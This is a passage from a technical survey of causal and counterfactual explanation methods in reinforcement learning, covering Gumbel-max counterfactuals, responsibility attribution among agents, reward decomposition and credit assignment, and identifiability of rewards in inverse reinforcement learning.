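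| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose a program chooses the next state by drawing a number between 0 and 1, with that range divided among the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The episode reached state 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, any number in that interval would lead to state 3. If the program used the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number would lead to state 4. The two programs have identical transition probabilities, so we couldn't determine which is right from any amount of data on which states follow which actions.

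The first program's answer is also odd. The alternative action leaves state 2 as likely as before and makes state 3 less likely, yet the outcome changes from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule this out. Suppose outcome i occurred, and switching actions changes its probability from pᵢ to pᵢ′. Another outcome j can replace it only if

pⱼ′ / pⱼ > pᵢ′ / pᵢ.

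In the example, these ratios are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5 for states 1 to 4. Only state 4 could have replaced state 2.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome j its own noise term gⱼ, drawn from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ.

This reproduces the probabilities pⱼ exactly. To infer the noise, a program can draw many sets of noise terms and keep those that lead to the observed outcome. It then replaces each pⱼ with pⱼ′ and finds the new largest value.

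The model supplies the missing assumption without evidence of how the gates work. If the only outcomes are "out" and "not out", switching gates changes neither probability, so by counterfactual stability the robot would have failed at gate B as well. If the outcomes also record which gate the robot is at, the gates themselves are unchanged, but the two actions no longer have any outcomes in common. Finding gate A shut then gives no information about the noise terms for gate B, and the probability that the robot would have got out at gate B is ½.

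### Replaying a thousand patients

Oberst and Sontag used the Gumbel-max model to look for faults in a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients under a nearly optimal policy, then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the old one on two standard estimates, although it was actually much worse.

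They then replayed each patient's treatment under the new policy with the inferred noise. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but most of the five replays ended in discharge. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model predicted recovery because its inputs didn't include glucose, and patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. The researchers found this mistake in the model because the replays wrongly showed the patient recovering.

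### Bounds instead of one assumed model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across many causal models that fit the same transition probabilities. A direct search would have to consider every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair, and with 10 states and 4 actions there are 10⁴⁰ ways. The paper proves formulas that give the bounds without this search.

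Without further assumptions, the bounds are often 0 and 1, as they are for the gates. Lally and colleagues therefore require counterfactual stability and add a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make that outcome less likely under another action, and can't raise the probability of an outcome that was possible but didn't occur. In one of their examples, the Gumbel-max model breaks the second rule by raising the probability of such an outcome from 0.6 to 0.65, while their bounds keep it at exactly 0.6.

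These conditions narrow the bounds by excluding some models that fit the data. When the outcomes are "out" and "not out", the conditions exclude gates that open in turn. The bounds are therefore robust only if the real environment meets the conditions, and transition data cannot confirm that it does.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti also allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. They search for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have guaranteed a chosen expected return, even in the worst case within the bounds. In one episode, an agent on a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would have avoided the fire in most replays, but the agent would never have reached its goal. Changing two would have taken it to the goal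 in over 60% of replays. The number of changes needed therefore depends on which better outcome we compare the failure with.

In Frozen Lake, a task where an agent crosses slippery ice, the policies found this way had an average worst-case return of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions had to change. An investigator relying on it might blame one action even though changing only that action would not reliably have prevented the failure.

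### Causes and responsibility among several agents

When agents react to one another, changing one action also changes later ones. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study which actions count as causes of a particular outcome in such cases. In these decision processes, several agents act together and each observes only part of the state.

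The usual legal test is whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would use the second chance. Both actions have to change, so the but-for test counts leaving the water alone as part of the cause of death.

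A definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this by letting us hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. If the assassin still leaves the water alone at the second chance, changing the first action saves the victim, so the first poisoning alone is the cause. But the same rule gives the wrong answer in another case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. If we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause, even though the assassin would actually have switched to the water.

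Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. They then check whether each agent would have had the same information to act on in the altered episode. If so, its action is part of the cause. Otherwise, the action is a contingency, meaning a further change needed to prevent the outcome. In the first assassin example, the assassin would have found clean water at the second chance, so the second action is a contingency and only the first is a cause. In the second example, changing the assassin's action is enough to prevent the outcome, so the bodyguard isn't a cause.

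They also measure each agent's degree of responsibility. An earlier score, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, is m/k, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and contingency together. If several causes involve the agent, it gets the highest score. The assassin with two chances scores ½, but would score 1 without the plan to try again. An agent could therefore lower its score by being more determined to cause harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving the agent's own contingencies out of k, and they average over causes instead of taking the highest score.

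They tested the definitions on a two-against-two version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. A single scoreless draw with five cards per player had 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency. In games with six cards, the two agents made 12 choices in total. In at least half of these games, two or more choices counted as causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition but as contingencies under the new definition's information rule. Correcting such cases across all the games changed the agents' combined responsibility scores by up to 50–112%, depending on the scoring method. The choice of definition therefore matters, but the test doesn't show that the new definition is right, because the researchers judged the others by their own rule.

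They also assumed that the noise and the agents' policies were known, and used the Gumbel-max model to generate the altered games. Without such an assumption, the question can't be answered even in the simplest case, because trying gate A caused the robot's failure if the gates open in turn, but not if they open together.

Nashed and colleagues instead use the Chockler–Halpern score to rank the state features, rewards and other quantities that caused a planner to choose an action. A feature can be fully responsible for that choice even if the action made no difference to the outcome.

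### Dividing an action's effect

An action may change an outcome through the environment or through what agents do afterwards. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these two effects in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In their main example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated sepsis patient, and a clinician accepts or overrides each one. The treatment fails, but they estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation.

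To divide this effect, they compare three versions of the episode:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they actually were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The first increase, 0.374, is due to later decisions and makes up 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, is due to the treatment's influence on the patient's condition.

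The two parts always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on the order of the changes. Suppose one robot can open a gate, and a second drives through only if it sees the gate open. The first robot left the gate shut, so nothing arrived. In the middle version, the second robot drives at a shut gate and fails, so later decisions get no credit and the environment gets all of it. If we had opened the gate first and then changed the second robot's decision, that decision would have got all the credit. Both the open gate and the decision to drive were necessary, so neither split is a fixed fact about the episode.

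The method then divides the first part among the agents. It builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which measures the effect that passes through chosen agents by letting only those agents change their later actions. The agents' separate effects need not add up to their joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. For some of these actions, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The method therefore uses Shapley values, with the agents as the players, to give shares that add up to the joint effect. As the simulated clinician overrode the AI less often, the clinician's share fell to zero and the AI's share rose, as expected.

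In the main example, the researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's later responses might bear 73.5% of the blame. This figure leaves out the AI's share of the effect, so it too depends on the order of the changes.

A second experiment shows why it matters how an action affects the outcome. A language model instructed two trained agents to collect and deliver objects. Forcing one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one had the same total effect as forcing the language model to order that agent to do so. But the order affected the result only through the agent's response, while the agent's action also affected the environment directly.

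The environment's part can be divided among later states according to how much uncertainty about that part would fall if the luck at each state were known. For the sepsis patient, almost all the uncertainty came from step 13. A state that passes on the effect with certainty gets no credit, because this method identifies only where luck mattered.

To infer the noise, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible outcomes have an order and that a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome. In effect, this divides a range of random numbers among the states, as in Oberst and Sontag's example, so the answer can depend on the order chosen. In the sepsis simulator, five other random orders gave similar average results, but the answers for individual patients could still differ, so the 82% has to be checked separately. The researchers suggest using bounds where the assumption is doubtful.

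### Rewinding a driving scene

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CEMA, a method for explaining an agent's decisions that needs only a model that can simulate possible futures. They apply it to a simulated self-driving car. In one scene, another car cuts in front and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. To explain this, CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change, simulates 100 futures, and sorts them by whether the self-driving car changes lanes.

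CEMA looks for teleological causes, which are what the action gained, and mechanistic causes, which are what prompted it. To find the teleological causes, it averages each part of the reward, such as travel time or collisions, over futures with the lane change and subtracts the average over futures without it. The main gain was a shorter trip. To find the mechanistic causes, CEMA uses a logistic regression to predict the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviour, then ranks the features by their weights. The important features included the other car's low speed and its braking.

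In four driving scenes, the causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations by the developers of the car's planning system. It found the same main causes after the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the first scene to 20, which gave 180 features, most of them irrelevant.

The comparison of average rewards comes from randomised trials, but CEMA doesn't randomise the car's action. Suppose the car ahead slows down in half the futures. The trip always takes 12 seconds if the self-driving car changes lanes. If it stays in its lane, the trip takes 10 seconds behind a fast car and 20 behind a slow one. If the self-driving car changes lanes only behind a slow car, its trips average 12 seconds with a lane change and 10 without. The lane change seems to add 2 seconds, although it saves 8 whenever the car makes it. Rewinding to just before the action reduces this problem, since all the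 futures then share the same traffic up to that point. Simulating both choices in every future would remove the problem.

The mechanistic ranking has a better basis because the simulator draws the other drivers' goals and routes at random. But a driver who plans to turn right also brakes, so the regression may not show whether the self-driving car responds to the plan or the braking, while changing each separately would.

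Gyevnar and colleagues call the simulated futures counterfactual worlds, but CEMA draws new noise for each one instead of inferring the original noise. Its results therefore describe what tends to happen from the earlier moment and may be wrong about what would have happened in the recorded scene.

Suppose one approaching driver in ten is distracted. When the self-driving car pulls out slowly, attentive drivers brake in time and distracted ones hit it. When it pulls out quickly, attentive drivers still avoid it and distracted ones hit it half the time. After a crash that follows a slow start, simulating new futures from before the car pulled out shows that pulling out quickly avoids a collision 95% of the time. But only a distracted driver would have hit the car, so pulling out quickly would have had only a 50% chance of preventing this crash. An engineer deciding how the car should pull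 out in future needs the first figure, while an investigator deciding whether the slow start caused this crash needs the second.

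## Which part of the reward, and which earlier event, accounts for a return?

A return is a single number, so it doesn't show which rewards or earlier events produced it. Researchers have split returns by type of reward, such as deliveries and collisions, and by time, giving each step of an episode a share. The shares usually add up to the original return, but this doesn't make them causal, because a step can receive a large share even if the return would have been the same without it.

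### Comparing actions one reward at a time

A delivery robot's reward might add points for deliveries and subtract points for battery use and collisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train agents that learn a separate Q-value, Q_c(s, a), for each part c of the reward, counting only the rewards from that part. The agent chooses the action whose Q-values have the largest sum.

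Suppose the robot can take a quiet street or a crowded one and has learned these values:

| | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 8 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| Crowded street | 9 | −1 | −5 | 3 |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |

The robot takes the quiet street because it expects fewer collisions there. This advantage of 4 alone outweighs the two disadvantages of 1.

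Some rewards have many more parts, such as the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2, which had over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it needs only the collision advantage. If the advantages were 3 and 2 and the disadvantage were 4, neither advantage would outweigh it alone, so the explanation would list both, along with the disadvantage that makes both necessary.

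The explanation is faithful for an agent that chooses this way, because the agent adds up these numbers to make its choice. If we reduced the collision advantage from 4 to 1, the robot would switch to the crowded street. But the numbers are only predictions, and the crowded street may be safe. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The values guide the first network's training but don't determine its choices, so an analyst has to check that the choices agree with the values.

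All the parts must also describe the same future behaviour. In an earlier method, hybrid reward architecture, each part's values assume that the agent will later act to maximise that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues watched such an agent stand next to a treasure and walk into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold values assumed it would fetch some gold next, and its treasure values assumed it would take the treasure next, so waiting seemed to promise both. They fix this with the update

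Q_c(s, a) ← r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺),

where a⁺ is the action with the largest total in the next state s′, so every part assumes the same next action. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, every part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

They also found that in the lunar lander task, the decision to fire the main engine near the landing pad depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad. Shaping rewards are extra rewards meant to guide training. The result was surprising because the penalty for crashing should have mattered most near the pad.

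### What each part of the reward depends on

The table doesn't show what the robot saw that made it expect collisions. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, address this by learning a mask for each part of the reward. The mask hides some of the state, and training gives it three properties:

- Sufficiency: what remains visible is enough to predict that part of the reward.
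- Sparsity: the mask hides as much as possible.
- Orthogonality: masks for different parts have as little in common as possible.

The researchers also alter features they know to be irrelevant, such as a displayed score, and train the network to keep its representation of the state unchanged.

The test game was Gopher, in which a farmer earns rewards for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. In one state, a saliency map for the Q-value of filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The score rises because the farmer has earned a reward, so the map highlighted an effect of the reward rather than its cause. A map for the predicted immediate reward highlighted the ground and the farmer's body, and the learned masks picked out the farmer and the gopher more precisely.

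When the agent saw only the unmasked parts of the state, it chose the same action as it did with the full state 84.6% of the time in Gopher, but only 65.8% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements, it did so 88.2% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, so the masks made under those requirements had hidden information that the agent needed. The rewards in Ms. Pac-Man are harder to separate because they depend on one another. For example, eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible.

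The masks are only partly causal. Lu and colleagues used their own knowledge of the game to rule out the scoreboard, but otherwise a mask keeps whatever predicts the reward. If the gopher always had a shadow, a sparse mask could keep the shadow and hide the gopher, and we could detect the mistake only by moving one without the other.

### Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

Many tasks give a reward only at the end of an episode. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network to predict the final return after every step. The credit for a step is the change in this prediction:

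credit at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1.

If the predicted return rises from 2 to 7 when the robot picks up the key to a customer's building, that step receives a credit of 5. The credits add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the actual return. Each episode's total reward is therefore unchanged, so the same policies remain optimal.

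Ideally, each credit equals the difference between successive Q-values. The expected future reward after any step is then zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate credit without waiting for the episode to end.

A network can predict the return well without identifying its cause. If the state at the customer's door shows that the robot has the key, the network's prediction can rise only then, instead of when the robot picked the key up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network the changes between consecutive states.

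Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard training algorithm led to higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23. It helped most in games with long delays before rewards. In Bowling, it moved credit to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. The researchers warn that errors in RUDDER's return predictions can create spurious rewards, because the prediction may change when the true expected return does not.

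### A sign that announces a reward

Assigning credit by prediction can credit something that has no effect, even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose the robot earns 10 if the customer is at home and 0 otherwise. The customer is at home on half the days, and a sign along the route shows whether they are in. The robot always continues to the door.

Before the robot reaches the sign, the correct prediction is 5. If the sign shows that the customer is in, the prediction rises to 10, and this step receives a credit of 5. But if someone had removed the sign, the robot would still have earned 10, because the customer being at home causes both what the sign shows and the reward. The prediction would have stayed at 5 until the customer opened the door, and that step would have received the credit instead.

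This doesn't mislead the agent during training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, with ideal credits, an action's average credit equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the current state. Suppose the robot could also turn back at the sign. When the customer is in, continuing has a Q-value of 10 and turning back has one of 0. Subtracting the earlier prediction of 5 gives credits of 5 and −5. These still differ by 10, the amount the robot gains by continuing.

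The difference between two actions' credits in the same state is therefore causal, provided that the state includes every confounder and the agent has tried both actions. A single action's credit may not be causal. RUDDER's Bowling example shows single credits from one episode, so confirming that those actions caused the reward would require replacing them and checking whether the score falls.

### Learning a hidden reward for each step

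Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every step has its own reward, which the agent can't observe, and that the return is the sum of these rewards. Their method, generative return decomposition, models the hidden reward as

r_t = g(c ⊙ s_t, d ⊙ a_t) + noise,

where c and d are lists of zeros and ones that switch each state and action variable off or on. Training adjusts g, c and d until the predicted rewards add up to the recorded returns, with a penalty for each variable left on. The method also learns which variables affect the next state. The policy then sees only the state variables that affect the reward, either directly or through other variables.

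Zhang and colleagues argue that returns, states and actions are enough to identify the reward function and the causal graph under these conditions:

- The records contain the full state, and there are no hidden confounders.
- Variables don't affect one another within the same step.
- The graph and the reward function stay fixed over time.
- The noise is additive and independent.
- Faithfulness holds, as Yu, Ruan and Xing also assume.

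These conditions aren't quite enough. The proof uses a regression that penalises large weights to estimate the reward function. Such a regression has a unique solution even when several reward functions fit the data equally well. Suppose that on every trip the robot passes one gate when it leaves the depot and another when it arrives. A reward of 2 at the first gate, 2 at the second, or 1 at each would produce identical returns. To tell these apart, we would need some trips that pass only one gate.

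The sign raises the same problem. If it is always right, a reward for seeing that the customer is in and a reward for the delivery fit the returns equally well. The method can avoid crediting the sign only if the data include enough cases in which the sign and the outcome disagree, because then only the delivery reward fits.

Even a correct answer would show only where the environment gives the reward. If the robot needs a key to make the delivery, picking up the key still has a hidden reward of zero. Someone would have to trace the delivery back through the learned dynamics to find out that the key mattered.

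Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots that received only a total reward at the end of each episode. It outperformed earlier methods, including the one in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), on all eight. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it reached a return of about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative.

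The learned graph was also partly right for the four-legged Ant robot, which has 111 state variables, 84 of them unused. The method correctly left the displayed unused variables out of the reward, but it drew some false edges between state variables. It correctly linked every action variable to the reward, since the reward penalises large movements. Adding noise to the unused variables didn't affect the agent trained with this method, but it made agents trained with the other methods perform worse.

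However, the graph depends on the strength of the penalty. On the Swimmer robot, training without the penalty on state variables kept 78% of those variables as causes of the reward and led to an average return of 159. A moderate penalty kept 66% and led to an average return of 262, while a strong one kept 17% and led to 158. The returns varied widely between runs.

### Asking a language model for the causes

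*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) introduces explanatory world models. Despite their name, these explain past outcomes rather than predict what follows an action. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments, takes a record of past events, identifies those that contributed to each outcome, and gives each of these events a weight between 0 and 1.

A program then moves the reward from the outcome to the named events in proportion to their weights. Suppose the event "collected stone" has 2 points, and the language model gives making a pickaxe a weight of 0.8 and placing a table a weight of 0.4. Making the pickaxe then receives 1.33 points and placing the table receives 0.67. The program can repeat this for the causes of those events, up to a chosen depth. The total reward stays the same throughout.

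In one episode of the survival game Crafter, an agent earned 0.5 points for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone, but received all 4 points at the end. The first round of redistribution moved the 4 points to these three achievements, and the second moved some of the points to the table and the pickaxe. Wood received the largest share in the end because several later achievements depended on it.

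Credits can add up to the total reward however it is divided among events, so conservation is no evidence that the shares are right. Requiring conservation can even prevent the shares from matching the events' effects. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for a delivery that requires both a key and a charged battery. If either were missing, the return would be 0, so each makes a difference of 10. These differences add up to 20, but conserved credits must add up to 10. If the key gets a credit of 5, that is only half of what the robot would have lost without it.

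The credits helped agents learn. In Crafter, where episodes last up to 1,000 steps, they led to about twice the return of the method in *Latent Reward* (2024), which uses a language model to design performance measures and learns how they relate to the return. In WordCraft, where an agent combines items to make new ones, only the agent with explanatory credits solved the harder tasks. It did almost as well as an agent whose credits came from the true recipes.

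These games suit a language model because it already encodes facts such as that people make pickaxes from wood. In a simulated film-recommendation task, the credits worked better than giving the agent a separate reward for each recommendation, but less well when the researchers hid the film titles. In a video-recommendation task with mostly anonymous labels, the credits worked worse than the separate rewards.

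In another video task, the return rose from 3.8 to 13.2 because of a rule derived from an explanation, not because rewards were moved. The rule kept simulated users from leaving by blocking videos similar to earlier ones.

A language model has probably learned that a sign doesn't bring a customer home. One of the prompts also includes an instruction to consider whether the outcome would have been less expected without an event. But nobody removes the event and reruns the episode, so in an unfamiliar environment the answer may be only a plausible guess. The fluent but mostly wrong explanations of Crafter policies described earlier show that this can happen.

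### Testing which decisions matter

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) first tests which state variables an agent's actions control. It compares how often each variable changes after each of two actions, and treats the variable as controlled if the rates differ by more than chance would explain. It calls the decisions that lead to such changes "bookmarks". At each bookmark, it compares the average return after each action.

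In the test task, the agent sees the brand of a broken watch and decides whether to repair it. If it does, it receives the sale price 50 steps later, minus partly random transport costs. In all 20 runs, the program correctly found that the decision controlled only whether the watch was repaired. It reached 95% correct decisions after an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The task suits this method because only the first decision matters.

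This method gives the announcing sign no credit because the robot's actions don't change it. Even if the robot could light the sign by pressing a button, pressing it would not change the average return. The program at first chooses at random whether to press the button, so comparing the average returns with and without pressing is an experiment.

The method needs a fully observed state with few variables, and enough random trials to compare the actions. The test can also fail to detect that an agent controls a variable, because it measures only how often the variable changes. For example, moving left and moving right both change a robot's position at every step, so the program would treat position like a clock, which changes whatever the robot does.

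Language-model agents work with text that has no fixed set of variables, so Selvakumar replaces the causal test with a rule. Every tool call that changes something counts as a bookmark, and calls whose output resembles the final output get more credit. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.8%, though each method was trained only once. Without the causal test, a call that saved a note about the customer could earn credit even if deleting the note would change nothing.

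Other methods estimate whether the reward would still have come if the agent had acted differently. This is the right comparison for finding the sign of an action's contribution, but Selvakumar points out that two of the main methods need a learned model to make it. That model can be wrong about untried actions and hidden confounders, like any other world model.

In a simulator, we can remove one event and run the episode again with the same random seed. The robot still earns 10 without the sign, but earns nothing without the key. This method needs at least one extra run per event. Removing events one at a time can also miss a cause if another event would have produced the same return, just as changing one observation at a time can.

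## What does a learned or hidden reward function actually reward?

Splitting up a return requires a record of the rewards. Sometimes there is none, as when a doctor chooses treatments for reasons nobody wrote down. An analyst then has to infer the reward from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In other cases the reward comes from a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour. Developers train language models with reward models that give each response a single number and no reasons. But an analyst can query a reward model without limit, and so can learn much more about it from experiments than about a doctor's hidden reward.

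### Two rewards with the same best policy

Suppose the delivery robot moves along a chain of three states: depot, corner and customer. At the depot and the corner it can go forward or wait, and the episode ends at the customer. The robot earns 10 for reaching the customer and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9.

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), with Φ = 0 for final states, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

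r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 20 at the corner and 0 elsewhere. The Q-values below assume that the robot makes the best choices afterwards.

| State and action | r | r′ | Q-value under r | Q-value under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, forward | 0 | 0 + 18 − 0 = 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Depot, wait | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Corner, forward | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Corner, wait | 0 | 0 + 18 − 20 = −2 | 9 | −11 |

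Going forward is best in both states under both rewards. A robot trained on r′ should therefore still deliver, even though r′, read literally, seems to reward reaching the corner and punish deliveries. Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it never changes which action is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every Markov decision process.

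This matters when researchers interpret a shaped reward. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) uses an estimate of the agent's expected return as Φ and examines its weights. In a taxi task, having the passenger in the taxi had the largest weight. Picking up a passenger earns no bonus in this task, but it brings the taxi closer to the delivery reward. The weights therefore reflect the return the agent can expect from a state, rather than what the original reward function rewards.

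### What more data can't settle

A reward is partially identifiable if the data rule out some candidates but leave several. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which candidates remain given unlimited data of different kinds.

An optimal policy, the input to the algorithms Ng and Russell published in 2000, is consistent with the most reward functions. It shows which actions are best but not by how much, so a delivery could be worth 10 or 1,000. If the analyst sees only one of several equally good policies, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

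An agent that sometimes errs reveals more, if the analyst knows how the probability of an error depends on the value it loses. In a common model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. At the corner, the Q-values of 10 and 9 then make the robot go forward 73% of the time. If a delivery were worth 20, the Q-values would be 20 and 18, and the robot would go forward 88% of the time. But r′ also gives 73%, because its Q-values of −10 and −11 also differ by 1, and the probabilities depend only on that difference. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity to this dependence.

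Both rewards lead to the same distribution of trips, so, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, no method that uses only those trips can tell them apart, even with a million more.

Asking people to compare fragments of behaviour can help distinguish r from r′, because the step from the corner to the customer is better than the step from the depot to the corner under r but worse under r′. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward for every possible step, if people's errors follow the exponential model exactly. Comparisons between complete episodes leave some potential shaping undetected, because the added terms cancel over an episode.

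### Watching the agent somewhere else

Changing the discount factor can make r and r′ lead to different behavior. Suppose another robot has the same reward but γ = 0.5. Under r it still delivers, since going forward from the corner is worth 10 and waiting one step first is worth 5. Under r′, going forward is worth −10, while waiting forever is worth −2 / (1 − 0.5) = −4, so the robot would go to the corner and stay there.

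Changing the dynamics can also distinguish r from r′. Suppose the corner is now on a slope, and a robot that waits there rolls back to the depot. If the rewards in the table depend only on the state and action, a robot with r′ can repeatedly earn 18 for going forward and lose 2 for rolling back, so it never delivers, while a robot with r still does. But if r′ also depends on the next state, as in the formula, the robot loses 20 for rolling back instead of 2. The discounted gain from a round trip is then 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0, and the two robots behave alike. New dynamics therefore can't expose this kind of shaping unless the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action.

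*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) makes that assumption and shows that two environments are typically enough to recover the reward up to an added constant, if the agents err in a known way. The two environments must differ enough that, roughly, no shaping term other than a constant is the same in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and to experts who differ only in their discount factors. The constant still can't be detected, because in a task that never ends, adding it to every reward changes every policy's return equally.

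*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the analyst choose the environments, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The earlier test of whether the robot minimises time or avoids mud also used an environment the analyst chose. Like that test, all these results require an agent that adapts to each environment.

A reward function inferred in one environment can also fail in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward function that gives 4 for the first state and 0 for the second has the same average as one that gives 0 and 4, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to the first state, the first function gives 4 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the next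 state, the average reward inferred for an action can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the dynamics have changed.

### Explaining doctors by the outcomes they seem to want

In medicine, nobody can choose environments freely. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, narrow the candidates by assuming a form for the reward:

R(h, a) = w₁ E[Y₁(a) | h] + w₂ E[Y₂(a) | h] + …

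Here h is the patient's history, and Yᵢ(a) is the value that outcome i, such as tumour volume, would take next under treatment a. A model estimates these outcomes from medical records. The program then searches for weights whose best policy produces outcomes similar to those of the doctors' policy. If the weight on tumour volume is larger than the weight on side effects, the doctors treat aggressively.

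Estimating the outcomes of untried treatments from records requires coverage and no hidden confounders, as does any interventional world model. The outcome model also has to correct for doctors choosing treatments in response to the patient's history.

Bica and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated patient histories, with true weights of −0.3 for tumour volume and −0.7 for side effects. Over ten runs, it recovered the weights better than the alternatives. A version without the correction found the right trade-off but varied more between runs, and a version that ignored the patient's history failed.

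They then applied it to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The resulting policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which the researchers say fits medical guidelines. They say the weights describe how doctors effectively behave, whether or not doctors calculate anything like them.

The weights may not show what the doctors want. A doctor who cares only about curing an infection would also seem to care about temperature, because a high temperature is a sign of infection. A drug that lowered the fever without treating the infection would score well under the inferred reward, though no such doctor would choose it. The weights are also ambiguous if treatments always change two outcomes together. If every antibiotic lowers temperature and white cell count by one unit each, weights of −0.6 and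 −0.2 fit the doctors' choices as well as −0.2 and −0.6.

### Accurate on preferences, wrong about the task

A reward model can learn from pairs of episodes in which someone has marked the better one. Training usually assumes that people prefer B to A with probability

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two episodes, and adjusts r to make the recorded choices likely.

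Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, study reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts new preferences well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent maximises it. They generated 52,326 preferences from a known reward for each of three simulated robots, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

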